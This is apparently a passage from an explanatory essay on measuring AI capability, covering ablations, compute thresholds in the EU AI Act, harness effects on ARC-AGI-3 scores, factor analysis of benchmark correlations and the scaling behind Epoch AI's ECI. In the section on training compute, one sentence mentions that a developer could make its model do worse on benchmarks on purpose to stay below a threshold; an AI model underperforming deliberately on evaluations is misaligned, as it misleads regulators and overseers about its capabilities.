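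Lassiter and Bent's survey of evaluation methods in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a simpler measure of tool use. The Tool Dexterity Index gives an agent +1 for using a tool optimally, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that uses a tool optimally in six of ten opportunities, misuses one in two and ignores a better one in two scores 0.3. Unlike a count of tools, this score can fall when an agent is given more tools, because it then has more to misuse or overlook.

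### Whether the parts make up the capacity or result from it

In reflective measurement, the construct causes the indicators. A fever raises the reading of a thermometer under the tongue and of another in the ear. In formative measurement, the indicators make up the construct. *Position* (2025), a call for tests designed for AI in place of human ones, sets out both kinds of model. In simplified form they are:

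reflective: x = ν + λξ + ε

formative: η = γ₁y₁ + γ₂y₂ + …

In the reflective model, ξ is the construct, λ is how strongly the indicator x responds to it, ν is a baseline and ε is error. In the formative model, the construct η is the sum of the indicators y, weighted by γ.

One way to tell whether a score is formative or reflective is to imagine changing a single indicator. A larger memory store raises a checklist score only because the formula counts memory, just as a higher score on one axis raises the AAI-Index, so a score calculated from an agent's parts is usually formative. Task results can be reflective, since a model that becomes better at reasoning may improve in law, chemistry and programming together.

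According to *Treating reflective indicators as causal-formative indicators in order to compute factor score* (2016), anyone who calculates an individual's score as a weighted sum treats the results as formative, even if the theory behind them is reflective. A builder who adds up test results may still believe that one ability caused them all, but the arithmetic can't show this, so the builder has to defend that belief separately.

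The two models call for different evidence. Indicators with a common cause should correlate, so high correlations count in favour of a reflective measure. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) explain that formative indicators may be conceptually distinct and need not agree with each other. Suppose a survey of a hundred agents found a correlation of 0.8 between having a long-term memory and having a planner. This might be because expensive products come with both, so the correlation would not show that adding the two together measures competence. A correlation near zero would not count against the index either.

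Franke and colleagues quote two requirements from a 1991 paper by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox that do apply. The list of parts should be complete, because "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct", and the builder needs external criteria to give the total a meaning. For an agent, the criterion could be success at work not used to build the index. Some methodologists reject formative measurement entirely and deny that measures can cause the thing they measure. In their view, an index over parts is only a summary, but anyone who uses it to make predictions needs the same outside evidence.

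Even an index that predicts success may do so only through some of its parts. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) distinguishes effects that run through the construct from effects of the separate indicators. If the parts affected success only through the index, two agents with the same total would do equally well, whatever their scores on each part. A researcher can test this by checking whether, among agents with equal totals, those with better memory do better. Upreti and colleagues similarly expect agents with equal task scores but different profiles to fail in different ways once people deploy them.

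### When one part needs another

A planner that divides a week's work into thirty steps is of little use if the agent has forgotten by step twelve what it decided at step three. However good or bad the memory is, an additive formula adds the same number of points for the planner, and a multiplicative one, such as the geometric mean in the AAI-Index, raises the total by the same factor. An evaluator can find out which formula is more accurate by running the agent with neither component, with each alone and with both. The success rates below are invented.

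| Set-up | If effects add | If effects multiply | If the planner needs memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Memory only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Planner only | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Both | 50% | 60% | 60% |

If the effects add, the planner adds 20 percentage points to the success rate with or without memory. If they multiply, it doubles the success rate either way. The two formulas agree when the agent has neither part or only one of them, and differ by ten points when it has both.

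Many ablations remove one component at a time from the complete agent but never test it with both the planner and memory removed. This can hide whether the components' effects add or multiply. Suppose an agent scores 60% with both components, 40% with only the planner and 30% with only memory. These results fit the multiplicative rule if the agent scores 20% with neither component, and the additive rule if it scores 10%.

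In the last column, the planner has no effect on its own, but adding it to an agent with memory doubles the success rate from 30% to 60%. Neither formula fits, since both would predict 30% for the complete agent from the other three results. A geometric mean that counts a missing component as zero does reward having both, but it also gives a score of zero to the agent with only memory, which completes 30% of its tasks.

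The evaluator would need many tasks to tell whether the components' effects multiply or add. The interaction is the score with both components, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. It is 10 points if the effects multiply and 0 if they add. With a separate sample of 400 tasks for each set-up, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 9 points either way, and with 100 tasks it is about 18. Using the same tasks in every set-up would usually narrow the interval. Removing a component can also do unrelated damage, for example if the agent is still instructed to consult a planner that is no longer there.

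A real but incomplete example comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history reached 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, which summarises a long history. On the public games, its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with neither setting and 38.3% with both, and with both it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so one of them may account for nearly all of the gain, or each may depend on the other.

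### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is probably the most important structural measure in public policy. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The model's developer has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

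There is a good case for these thresholds. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Large training runs are fairly hard to hide because they need many chips and a lot of money. Among models trained by similar methods, those trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer could stay below a benchmark threshold by making its model do worse on purpose, but to stay below a compute threshold it would have to use less compute. The Act also treats the figure as a presumption, which a developer can contest, and lets the Commission designate models below it on other grounds.

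The weakness of training compute as a measure of capacity is that training methods change. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model that it outperforms on most benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gained more from using compute to train a smaller model further, including practice at reasoning, than from making the initial training run bigger. Both models are probably above 10²⁵ operations, so the Act's threshold would still cover both, but a capacity score that ranked models by compute would put them in the wrong order.

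### How biologists tested brain size

Brain size is also a structural measure, and biologists have checked it against performance. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species (23 primates, six other mammals and seven birds). In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube through the open ends. The researchers then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal failed a trial if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly found food under one container, then watched the experimenter move it to another. Searching under the original container counted as an error.

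Absolute brain volume predicted performance best across the species. Brain size relative to body mass had no significant effect overall, although it did predict performance among primates, less strongly than absolute volume. The study therefore showed which of two plausible measures of brain size was the better predictor, as well as confirming that brains matter.

It was less clear what the animals' scores measured. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, objected that the result gives no insight into the evolution of self-control. Self-control is usually defined as turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, and neither task offered that choice. Parts of the data also had little variation to explain. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) reanalysed the A-not-B results and found that only monkeys and apes did better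 than chance, though some of the other groups were tiny (three species of birds and one rodent).

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) then gave the cylinder task to birds from a genus that the original study had left out. Five ravens succeeded on every trial, as the chimpanzees had, though ravens' brains measure 14.5 cubic centimetres and chimpanzees' 368.4. Jackdaws (5.2 cubic centimetres) succeeded on 97% of trials, and gorillas (490.4) on 94.4%. Yet across ten bird species, absolute brain volume still predicted performance, and better than relative volume did. Absolute volume was therefore a useful predictor among primates and among birds, but not for comparisons between the two groups. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons might be a better predictor, since a larger brain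 doesn't necessarily contain more of them.

AI researchers could copy most of this design. They would choose rival structural measures beforehand, such as training compute, parameter count and memory store size, and give every agent the same tasks, with no points for having the parts. They would also need to correct for shared origins, as biologists do for shared ancestry, because twenty models fine-tuned from one base model are not twenty independent cases. Another team would then test agents built by very different methods, as Kabadayi and colleagues did with ravens. GPT-5 suggests that compute might predict poorly across such agents and still predict well within a series of models trained in one way. Unlike biologists, AI researchers can also add a component to an agent and test the same agent again.

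### The model or the model with its harness

Training compute belongs to the model, while most of the memory, tools and permissions on a checklist belong to the harness. A test score comes from the two together. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, measured how much this matters when it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

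| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each harness and come from different effort levels. The gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. All twelve scores come from one model, so training compute does not distinguish the two harnesses. A checklist would hardly distinguish them either, because both keep some context within a session and would plausibly get a 1 for memory on the Agency-Risk Index.

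Going from low to maximum effort adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness and 0.6 in the Provider Adapter, where a score of 98.0% leaves only two points to gain. The apparent interaction between harness and effort may therefore reflect this ceiling, rather than better memory making extra thought unnecessary. Harder games might have shown that effort matters in both harnesses.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. In July, discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI argued that it trains its models with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in its own products, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them in conditions in which they will rarely be used. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.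 ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results.

However, harness labels get lost when scores are repeated. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW reported that this figure spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and admitted that its own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra's score is about eight times Sol's when both come from the Standard harness, but almost thirteen times Sol's in the mixed comparison.

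A company that wants to buy an agent should look at results from the harness it will use. Someone comparing models needs a shared harness, and a regulator worried about misuse would want the strongest one a determined user could build. If a capacity score is reported with only the model's name, none of them can tell whether it applies to their case.

The boundary between the model and its parts can shift during a test. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave it a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for navigation, then added one for combat and another for modelling the patrols. An assessor who listed the agent's parts before the test would have recorded a sandbox but no planner.

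## What correlated test scores show about a general ability

The best argument for a single capacity score is that AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. If results in law, algebra and programming go up and down together from model to model, one number can stand in for most of them. Someone who knows a model's number can guess roughly how it would do on a test they haven't looked up.

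Psychologists have used correlated test scores to argue for a general ability in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain the pattern. The average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 among people and usually higher among language models.

Correlations between test scores directly support summarizing the scores with one number. They are much weaker evidence that models have a general ability that causes the scores, because several other processes produce the same correlations.

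### From a table of scores to a general factor

The calculation begins with a table with one row per model and one column per test. The analyst rescales the columns to have the same average and spread, then computes the correlation between every pair of columns.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the total variance is

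(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For ten tests, the first principal component accounts for 10% of the total variance if the tests are unrelated, 55% if every pair correlates at 0.5, and 91% if every pair correlates at 0.9. When all the correlations are positive, the component's weights must all be positive too, so finding positive weights adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves.

Factor analysis starts from the reflective model, which needs no baseline once the scores are rescaled:

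x = λf + e

Here f is the factor, λ is the test's loading on it, and e is the part of the score specific to that test. If one factor explains everything the tests share, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations and adds more factors if one isn't enough.

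Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. They shuffle each column many times, which destroys the correlations, and keep only the dimensions larger than nearly all of those in the shuffled tables.

### What the scores of AI models look like

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 remained. All the correlations between their twelve tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. (A first principal component would have taken at least 75%. It is larger because principal components have no error term, so percentages from the two methods aren't comparable.)

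They had expected the tests to fall into four groups from the CHC theory of human abilities, which is also the basis for the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues. That model failed because it gave negative variances, which are impossible, for two of the four abilities. Their final model has a general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading. It fit acceptably only after they allowed extra correlations between three pairs of tests, so they based the model partly on the same data they fitted it to.

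Nine of the twelve tests also come from one multiple-choice battery, and none measures spatial ability or memory. Such similar tests would correlate more strongly than a varied set. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this but reply that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test needs problems that are new to the person taking it, but a language model may have learned the answers or methods from its training text, in which case a high score would reflect achievement.

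Newer models show a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. They treat this result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

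The general dimension is smaller in the more varied data behind the ECI. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component explains about half the variance. Many models were missing scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This probably makes the tests look more correlated than they are, because it assumes that models with similar scores on other tests would also score similarly on the missing one.

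Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively badly at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

### A general factor without a general ability

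In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any general ability behind them. Suppose there are thousands of independent skills, and each of ten tests draws on a random half of them. A model's score on a test is the sum of its levels in the skills the test uses. Any two tests share about a quarter of all the skills, which is half of what each one uses, so they correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component then accounts for about 55% of the variance, and the other nine account for about 5% each.

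In a factor analysis, a single factor would fit these results almost perfectly, with loadings of about 0.71. But this general factor is just a total of many separate skills. Only about one skill in a thousand affects all ten tests, and being good at one skill doesn't make a model better at another.

That total can still be useful. Suppose someone writes an eleventh test that draws on half of the same skills. A single earlier test correlates with it at 0.5, but the sum of all ten correlates with it at 0.67. But if the new test uses skills from outside the original pool, the correlation is zero. A capacity score could therefore work well on familiar kinds of test and fail on an unfamiliar one, and the factor analysis would not reveal this beforehand.

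Thomson's explanation works only if tests overlap heavily in the skills they use. In his model, the correlation between two tests equals the fraction of the pool of skills that each one uses, so an average correlation of 0.73 would require every test to use almost three quarters of the pool. That seems too much for tests as different as history and algebra, but it is more plausible for language models, since almost every test requires them to read a question, follow instructions and answer in the right format.

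Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, can explain the correlations without such overlap. In this account, abilities that start out unrelated come to correlate because each helps the others grow. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary follows more of a mathematics lesson and learns new words there. Something similar might happen in training if a model that reads better also learns more from worked solutions.

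*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the statistical pattern psychometric g and its supposed cause psychological g. In Thomson's account and in mutualism, psychometric g exists but psychological g does not.

### Release date as a shared cause

AI models' test scores also correlate because newer models are better at nearly everything. A table of scores that spans several years will therefore show strong correlations even between tests with little else in common. This effect hardly matters when psychologists test a group of people.

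Suppose two tests x and y correlate at 0.90, and each correlates at 0.93 with release date d. Their correlation with the date held fixed is

(r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²)) = (0.90 − 0.865) / (1 − 0.865) ≈ 0.26

Among models released at the same time, a high score on one of these tests would be weak evidence of a high score on the other, even though the raw correlation is 0.90.

In real data, the effect is smaller. Krakauer had 19 models with scores on all five of his core tests. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each test. When he subtracted a straight-line trend from each test, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between the tests stayed positive and averaged 0.71. The passage of time therefore inflates the general factor in these data, but a steady trend does not account for most of it.

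This adjustment doesn't show how much of the 90% was spurious, because the calculation is the same whether developers have improved many separate skills or one general ability. The date stands in for more computing power, more data and better training methods. If these have improved separate skills, the shared trend is misleading and the analyst should remove it. But if they have raised one general ability, removing the trend also removes part of that ability.

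Dates matter less for the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac studied, because half the models in the larger pool they selected from had been on the leaderboard for less than five months. But those models differed enormously in size, and greater size can raise many scores at once in much the same way.

### Separating size from ability

In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspected that the factor was little more than a stand-in for model size. The paper used results from 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems.

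Kearns compared two existing methods with his own. Ordinary factor models include capabilities and test-specific errors but leave out model size. Observational scaling laws, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use principal components as estimates of capability and leave out the errors. Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both size and errors. In it, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. He also transformed the scores because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as model size increases, staying near the level of guessing at first, then rising and flattening near 100%.

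In the ordinary factor model, fitted to the untransformed scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory and best explained as a proxy for size.

Kearns's own results don't support such a strong conclusion. He also fitted a version with the transformed scores but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so transforming the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor. The models also allow the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still sit above them, as it does in the CHC theory. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size, measured by parameter count, therefore explains only part of the pattern, though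 parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale because it ignores the amount of training data.

The evidence for including size in the model is also mixed. Statistics that weigh fit against the number of parameters were better with size included, while the absolute measures of fit were slightly better without it. Kearns then hid one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the hidden results of the highest-scoring models. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for the observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Both did much better than size alone, which suggests that the test scores contain information about capability that size does not.

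### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as AI developers changed their methods. He divided the models into four periods and calculated the first component for four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
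| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that all the leading companies took the same approach in the second period, training larger models on more data, so their models differed mainly in scale. Companies then began to specialise, and some trained models to reason at length before they answered.

The fall to 64% is the most striking number, but it rests on four models, and Krakauer says he can't confirm it statistically. Even if the four tests were completely unrelated, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance across four models on average, because so few points can't spread out in many directions. The last row is therefore compatible with either a general factor that has almost vanished or a strong one that happens not to show in these four models.

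He has somewhat better evidence from the two middle periods. On five tests, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Each period covers about a year or less, so the general trend over time can't distort the results much. But with only seven models, a correlation of 0.71 between two tests, roughly the average in the later period, has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.95. The decline might also come from the tests. As models approach the maximum score, the differences between them shrink and chance makes up more of what is left, which lowers the correlations even if nothing about the models' abilities has changed.

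Krakauer also subtracted the first component from all five tests and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as specialisation, where improving one ability weakens another. But when five tests contribute about equally to a component, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whether or not there is a trade-off.

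After he removed the time trend, competition mathematics correlated at 0.86 with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with programming, but arithmetic correlated at only 0.47 with the science questions. This suggests that the tests form two groups beneath the general factor, although parallel analysis never supported a second component.

### Why studies find one, two or three factors

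The studies differ in how many dimensions they find and how large the first one is. Kearns also describes an early analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors across 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor and one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One |
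| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five, of which three are large |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | Three |

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A factor shows up only if several tests share it, so an analysis of five tests could hardly find separate factors for vision, computer use and long-term memory. Claudiness appeared in a collection that had several tests of agentic work. Sample size also matters, because a small second dimension that is clear in data from thousands of models looks like noise in data from 19.

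Analysts also use different rules to decide when to stop adding factors. Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, so they added a second. Burnell and colleagues kept three factors although their model did not meet the usual standards of fit, which they attributed to the small sample.

Differences in test difficulty can even produce more than one factor when there is only one ability. Suppose 100 models differ in a single ability. Only the best 75 pass the easy tests, and only the best 25 pass the hard ones. Any two easy tests correlate perfectly, and so do any two hard tests, but an easy test and a hard test correlate at only 0.33. A standard factor analysis would find two factors, and an analyst might well call them "basic skills" and "advanced reasoning".

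The three large factors in Kearns's data begin to rise at successively larger model sizes, and the third is strongest in some of the harder subtasks. He interprets them as different capabilities, from simple counting and parsing to multi-step reasoning, but they could also partly reflect how hard the subtasks are.

### Telling a deep ability from a contingent one

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do all that work because customers want models that are good at many things.

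Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But the component was only borderline significant, and one company's priorities provide much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would.

A developer could run such an experiment by training a model further on one narrow skill and then testing it on tasks that don't obviously use that skill. If the training raised a deep general ability, all the scores should improve. In Thomson's model, only the scores on tests that use the skill would improve. Under mutualism, the other abilities would improve gradually as training continued. Factor analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it uses only the differences between finished models' scores.

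Epoch AI suggests checking whether models' scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the general dimension. It is hard to tell what is unusual for a model, since outsiders rarely know what was in its training data. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the well-known exceptions are not a fair sample.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a small check of this kind, using three tests they adapted from neuropsychology. One was Raven's matrices, which psychologists regard as a classic measure of reasoning about new problems. The test-taker works out which figure completes a pattern. Across ten models, the combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, as we would expect if the models differed in a general ability. But the picture version of Raven's correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the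 95% interval for this correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true value could be substantial.

People averaged 81% on the picture version of the test and about 44% on a version made of symbols and text, whereas the models generally did better with text. A test that is a good indicator of general ability in people may therefore mostly measure how well a model interprets images.

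## Whether a step on the scale means the same amount everywhere

Correlated test scores can justify ranking models on one scale without showing how far apart the models are. But many public claims about AI progress depend on those distances. For example, someone who says that progress has sped up is comparing one year's gain with another's, which requires a unit that means the same amount across the scale.

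### Order, distance and ratio

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, though 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or time, also has a true zero, so multiples make sense.

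| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| This model is better than that one | Ordinal |
| The second upgrade brought twice the gain of the first | Interval |
| Progress is accelerating | Interval |
| This model is ten times better | Ratio |

A benchmark score that only counts correct answers is on a ratio scale, so 40% is twice 20%. But a model that goes from 20% to 40% on a mathematics test has not necessarily become twice as good at mathematics. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that this problem affects every current measure of AI, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Lewis thinks these measures rank models fairly well, but that nobody has shown that equal steps on them are equal steps in capability.

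### How Epoch AI fits the ECI

The ECI comes from an item response model, a kind of model that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts the score of an AI model on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

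Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so the fitting procedure searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. According to Epoch AI, for example, one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The predictions for both scores use the same C, so results like these raise the estimated difficulty of FrontierMath. When enough models have scores on several benchmarks, Epoch AI can also compare models with no benchmark in common.

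In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large parameter values. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026. This gives a range of plausible values for each AI model's capability, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. An AI model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end give little information about the model's capability.

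The data cannot determine the scale's zero or its unit. Capability (C) and difficulty (D) enter the equation only as the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every C and D changes no prediction. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Ho and colleagues fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now uses a linear conversion that puts them at 130 and 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. A linear conversion does preserve the relative sizes of gaps between scores, so if one gap is twice another before the conversion, it still is afterwards.

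### Where the distances come from

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scores of 27%, 50% and 88% correspond to capabilities one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, equal to it, and two units above it. Rising from 50% to 88% is therefore twice as large a gain in capability as rising from 27% to 50%. This holds only because the model uses a logistic curve. Other curves that rise from 0% to 100% give different distances. In the table, the step from 27% to 50% counts as 1.

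| Curve | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line that stops at 0% and 100% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Logistic curve | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gumbel curve that approaches 100% slowly | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Mirror image, which leaves 0% slowly | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The curves differ most at high scores. The last ten percentage points in the table are almost as big an advance as the 38 before them on the logistic curve, but about a quarter as big on the straight line.

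Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess organisations replaced the normal curve with the logistic one because weaker players were beating stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. For AI the evidence is less clear. Ho and colleagues found that the straight line predicted held-out scores about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.8% of the variance against 86.4%. But the logistic curve does better by 18 points on the Akaike information criterion, which judges the fit to all the data, and statisticians would usually count that as a clear preference.

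Lewis grants that the choice of curve hardly affects the overall pattern of scores. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a moderate change in the spacing would leave most charts looking similar. But this correlation gives little assurance that the distances between scores are right, because rank order is a poor measure of progress. A company that released a hundred small upgrades instead of one big one would climb a hundred places for the same improvement.

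He is more worried that the ECI gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape. Suppose that progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower band of ability, so smaller improvements produce equally large jumps in score. Distinguishing this from steady progress with the ECI requires assuming that benchmark curves differ only in position and steepness, but actual benchmarks vary in how closely they follow an S-shape.

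Epoch AI claims that ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came out about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimate for GPT-3 unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the model's assumptions produce the distances and there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

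### Equal slopes, different slopes or order alone

A Rasch model gives every question the same slope, meaning that each question separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. One more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question. Similarly, a chess player with a 100-point rating lead should score about 64% whether the opponent is a beginner or a master. This gives the unit a clear meaning, but real questions differ in slope, so anyone building a Rasch scale has to select questions with the same slope.

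The ECI uses the two-parameter model, which lets slopes differ, so its unit is less clear. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

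An increase from 140 to 150 on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. A point on the ECI is therefore a compromise between benchmarks, and its meaning depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes.

Mokken scaling assumes much less. Each test's expected score can follow any curve as ability increases, as long as it never falls. This suits a mixed collection of benchmarks, but it only ranks agents. Any stretching or squeezing of the scale that keeps the ranking fits the data equally well.

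Lewis concludes that no one gets everything they want from these measurement models. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and equal steps on that scale need not be equal steps in ability at the underlying work. Rankings carry over more easily, because a model that answers more mathematics questions correctly is probably better at mathematics, even if no one can say by how much.

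According to Lewis, the psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychologists assume attributes such as intelligence are quantities, then rely on statistical models to supply the units. He argues that this assumption is an empirical claim, which psychologists rarely test.

In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to use only the order of results to test the assumption that a step on the scale means the same amount everywhere. Suppose agent X does at least as well on test 2 as agent Y does on test 1, and Y does at least as well on test 3 as agent Z does on test 2. If results depend only on ability minus difficulty, X must do at least as well on test 3 as Z does on test 1. Repeated failures of this prediction would count against the assumption, but they might only mean that the tests' slopes differ, so this check suits a Rasch scale better than the ECI.

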